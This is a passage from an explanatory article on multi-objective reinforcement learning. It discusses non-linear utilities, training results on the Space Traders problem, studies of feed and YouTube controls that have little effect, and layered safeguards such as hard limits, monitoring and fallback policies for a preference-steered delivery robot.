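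None of this would matter with linear weights. *AETDICE* (2026) explains that applying the user's utility to the average return then gives the same result as averaging the utilities of single runs. With a non-linear utility, such as one that imposes a limit, the two methods can favour different policies. Linear weights would not help here, though, because the best policy lies in a concave part of the Pareto front, which linear weights cannot select.

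Vamplew and colleagues consider other solutions. An agent that has to meet the limit on every mission must take the indirect route both ways, which needs 22 units. An agent can instead choose between two policies at random before each mission. If the ship teleports out and returns indirectly with 65 per cent probability, and otherwise takes the indirect route both ways, it succeeds on 90.25 per cent of missions in an average of 13.2 units, which beats the best single policy on both measures. But about a third of the missions then take 22 units, and the rest carry a 15 per cent risk of failure.

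Later work has solved part of the problem. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) trained each of several versions 20 times and counted the final policies.

| Version | Best policy | Out indirect, back direct | Another policy within the limit | Policy that breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
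| Standard method | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Standard, shrinking learning rate | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Redesigned rewards, shrinking learning rate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redesigned rewards, one state added | 0 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Statistics from all missions | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Reducing the learning rate to zero during training removes most of the noise from the agent's estimates. With the standard rewards, this led the agent to learn the same wrong policy in every run, so agreement between training runs is not evidence that a policy suits the user.

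The redesigned rewards subtract a point whenever a ship is lost, so the agent on the far planet can learn how risky the outward trip was. With these rewards and a shrinking learning rate, the agent learned the best policy in all 20 runs. But when the researchers added one state between choosing the direct route and losing the ship, the agent again failed to learn the best policy, so a designer would have to find a new reward scheme for every environment.

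The last version keeps a running estimate of what happens on missions that never reach the current state. It found the best policy in 15 of 20 runs, but the other five ended below the 88 per cent limit, compared with two for the standard method. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. For a user who cares most about the limit, the column showing runs below it matters more than the first column.

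Ding and colleagues also explain why noise does more damage here than in ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent with a single reward loses almost nothing by confusing two actions with nearly equal scores, but when there are several rewards, such actions can have very different consequences. At a speed weight of 0.62, the delivery robot's Balanced policy scores 7 and Fast scores 6.96. If the robot overestimates Fast's score by 0.05, it switches to Fast, and safety drops from 7 to 2 even though the owner has not moved the slider.

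Methods that adjust the policy as a whole, as PPO does, avoid the state-by-state trap. But with non-linear utilities, the direction of improvement depends on the true average returns, which the agent can only estimate from a limited number of runs. The resulting error does not average out. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) proves that, because of this error, existing methods need a number of samples that grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes 16 times as much experience. The paper's method needs only four times as much, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

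This result covers utilities that are concave and smooth, meaning that each additional point is worth no more than the last and the slope never changes abruptly. A hard limit of 88 per cent falls outside the proof because the utility changes abruptly there. The policies are also random, so anyone who needs a ship to behave the same way on every mission still lacks a general method with such a guarantee.

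### People may not notice a dead control

A tester can use an axis sweep to find a control that has no effect, and this takes no more than an afternoon. Users don't have this tool, and studies of social media suggest that they can tolerate a useless control for a long time.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) let people adjust an experimental news feed with settings that either worked or responded at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

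A larger study found a much weaker effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 people browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed random portions of the feed, and others had no slider or a trivial button. The fake slider raised satisfaction by 0.13 points, compared with about one point on a seven-point scale in the 2018 study. Only about three in ten people who had a slider used it. The 2018 feed also showed just ten posts at a time, so even a random slider may have been useful there for bringing up new ones.

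*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason not to overstate the effect. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances. A designer therefore can't count on a slider that does nothing to satisfy users. But in both feed studies, people with a fake slider were about as satisfied as people with a working one, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed which slider was fake.

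Complaints are also an unreliable guide. In *Does This Button Work?*, a Mozilla study with 22,722 volunteers, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons. Many of those surveyed felt that the buttons changed nothing, but "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. Mozilla called the buttons ineffective, which is fair for the last two, but all four had some effect.

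*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a very different figure for the same button. Simulated users watched 40 videos on one topic, then clicked "Not interested" on every recommendation on that topic, one after another. This removed 88 per cent of the topic from the homepage on average, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video that was playing. The two studies are hard to compare because Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos of all kinds while using YouTube as they normally would. How effective a control appears evidently depends on how persistently people use it and where on the site its effect is measured.

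Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 people, 44 per cent of whom did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective, although it had less effect in the experiment.

The effect of a control may also wear off. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created TikTok accounts with identical viewing histories and then varied their behavior. Marking videos as "Not interested" reduced an unwanted topic, but the button is in a menu where many users may never find it. When accounts stopped marking videos and watched the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds. This may not be a fault, since someone who goes back to watching cooking videos may have changed their mind about cooking.

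All these systems are recommenders, and their buttons give feedback instead of setting weights. But the owner of a delivery robot is hardly better placed to tell whether a control works, because they never see the trip that another setting would have produced. A survey can show whether owners know about the slider and understand its label, but finding out whether it works requires measurement. If owners have to judge, they should watch pairs of trips recorded under different weights and say which had the higher weight on safety. If they do no better than guessing, the control is useless in practice, even if a sweep finds a small positive slope.

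### Should safety be one weight among others?

With linear weights, a large enough gain in speed can always outweigh a loss of safety. People who object to this usually want some losses ruled out entirely, rather than a larger weight on safety.

A threshold or a strict priority can set a safety limit that users' preference settings cannot override, provided the designer keeps the limit out of the preference vector. However, the agent gets no credit for being safer than the threshold requires. In the Space Traders problem, noisy estimates can also move a policy to the wrong side of the threshold, and an agent may miss the best policy that satisfies a limit on an average outcome.

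The rival proposal is a smooth trade-off in which each lost point hurts more than the one before. The agent is then cautious without treating 3.9 and 4.1 as different worlds, and it can still act when every option involves some loss. Suppose the robot scores each objective x as

−exp( −x / 2 ),

multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. Dropping from 10 to 8 now costs 0.01, and dropping from 4 to 2 costs 0.23. The robot drives Balanced for every speed weight from 0.07 to 0.87, then Brisk up to 0.97, and Fast only above that. With linear weights, Fast took over at 0.625 and Brisk never appeared.

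The designer can also apply the formula to each trip's score instead of to the average score. A robot that scores 7 on safety every trip then loses 0.03 per trip. A robot that scores 10 on seven trips out of ten and 0 on the other three has the same average score but loses an average of 0.30 per trip.

Smooth functions also have an advantage in training, because the guarantee of Ganesh and Aggarwal applies to them and not to cliffs. But the robot above still drives Fast at a weight of 0.98, so safety can still be traded away, though it takes a more extreme weight. The switching points also depend on the choice of 2 in the formula and on the units for safety, and nobody can tell from the formula what the robot will never do.

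In *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018), Vamplew and colleagues argued against building safety into a single reward and giving users one score, because legal, ethical and safety rules all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. Critics reply that any rule for combining the factors, however complicated, turns them into one objective again. That is mathematically correct, but if the agent keeps separate estimates, a person can inspect them and change the rule without retraining. For example, Fast and Balanced both score exactly 7 at a speed weight of 0.625, so a display with only that number would not distinguish a robot with a safety score of 2 from one with 7.

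Making the separate scores visible helps only if they measure the right things and somebody looks at them. It also doesn't settle how to combine them. Combining hard limits with smooth trade-offs seems best. Where designers can state a limit in physical terms and measure it reliably, they should enforce it outside the reward vector. Above the limit, a smooth trade-off gives the agent a reason to stay careful. Where nobody can say what the limit should be, a smooth function is better than an invented threshold that looks precise.

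### Safeguards, and what each leaves uncovered

None of the experiments above compares safeguards on the same agent, so the order here is based on reasoning. Safeguards that work even if the agent ignores its preference vector should come before those that depend on the agent or the user.

**Hard limits outside the vector.** A separate program checks every action and overrides the unsafe ones, for instance by capping the robot's speed within two metres of a pedestrian. It works no matter what the user enters or how badly the network responds, but it reduces performance. If the limit rules out Fast, an owner with weights of (0.8, 0.2) gets Brisk, worth 7.6 instead of 8.4. Overrides also put the robot into situations that the policy would not have chosen, so the program should run during training as well. It can't protect against anything its sensors miss, and it doesn't help a user whose comfort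 slider has no effect.

**A fixed weight on the basic task** keeps the car from staying parked, but only if the weight is large enough for the worst vector a user can enter. Suppose the time penalty in mountain car has a fixed weight of t, and the user divides a total weight of 1 between the two kinds of acceleration. If the 60-step escape uses 40 forward and 20 backward accelerations, its total penalty under an even split is 60t + 30, compared with 100t for staying put, so t must be above 0.75. If the user puts all the weight on forward acceleration, t must be above 1.

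A large fixed weight leaves the user's preferences with little influence, which may have happened with the driving agents in the table. A small one can fail to protect task performance, as the poor task scores of some humanoids with a fixed weight of 0.3 suggest. Any fixed weight also makes steering tests harder to interpret, because an axis sweep loses its guarantee.

**Designers can limit users to a tested range of preference vectors.** Falls and failed tasks cluster at the extremes, so removing the ends of the slider prevents many of these failures. Capping the delivery robot's speed weight at 0.6 leaves a margin below the weight at which it jumps to Fast. Some users do want extreme settings, though, and this limit makes those unavailable to them.

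The testing takes many runs. With five objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 1,001 weight vectors. If a robot completes 30 runs under one of them without falling, its true fall rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a fall per vector, or about 300,000 in all, which is realistic only in simulation. The range also holds only for the conditions tested.

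A preview of outcomes, like those suggested for sliders and inferred vectors, lets users catch jumps and side effects before they cause harm, but it doesn't protect users who click past it. The preview should come from measured runs of the same agent, because one calculated from theoretically optimal policies would describe an agent that follows preferences perfectly, which the real agent may not do. Keeping the preview accurate requires repeating the measurements after every change to the agent or its environment.

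**Monitoring the response in use.** The program compares the returns on each objective with those predicted from tests for the current preference vector. This can reveal faults that appear only after deployment, but it is too slow to replace a hard limit. If safety scores vary by about 3 points from trip to trip, detecting a one-point drop takes nearly 80 trips, assuming a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of catching a real drop.

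Users also rarely change their settings, so ordinary operation gives little information about how the system responds to a change. The designer could adapt the method that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok by restarting a recorded situation in simulation under two preference vectors and comparing the results. This puts nobody at risk, but it depends on a simulator that resembles real street conditions.

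When the monitor raises an alarm, control passes to a simpler **fallback policy** that takes no preference vector and so can't suffer from a steering fault. For the delivery robot, it might drive as Careful does and then park. The fallback policy also needs training and testing, especially from the awkward states in which the main policy is likely to leave the robot. A policy that has only started from rest may not help a robot that is already tipping over. Stopping is not always safe either, since a robot that halts in the middle of a crossing might harm someone.
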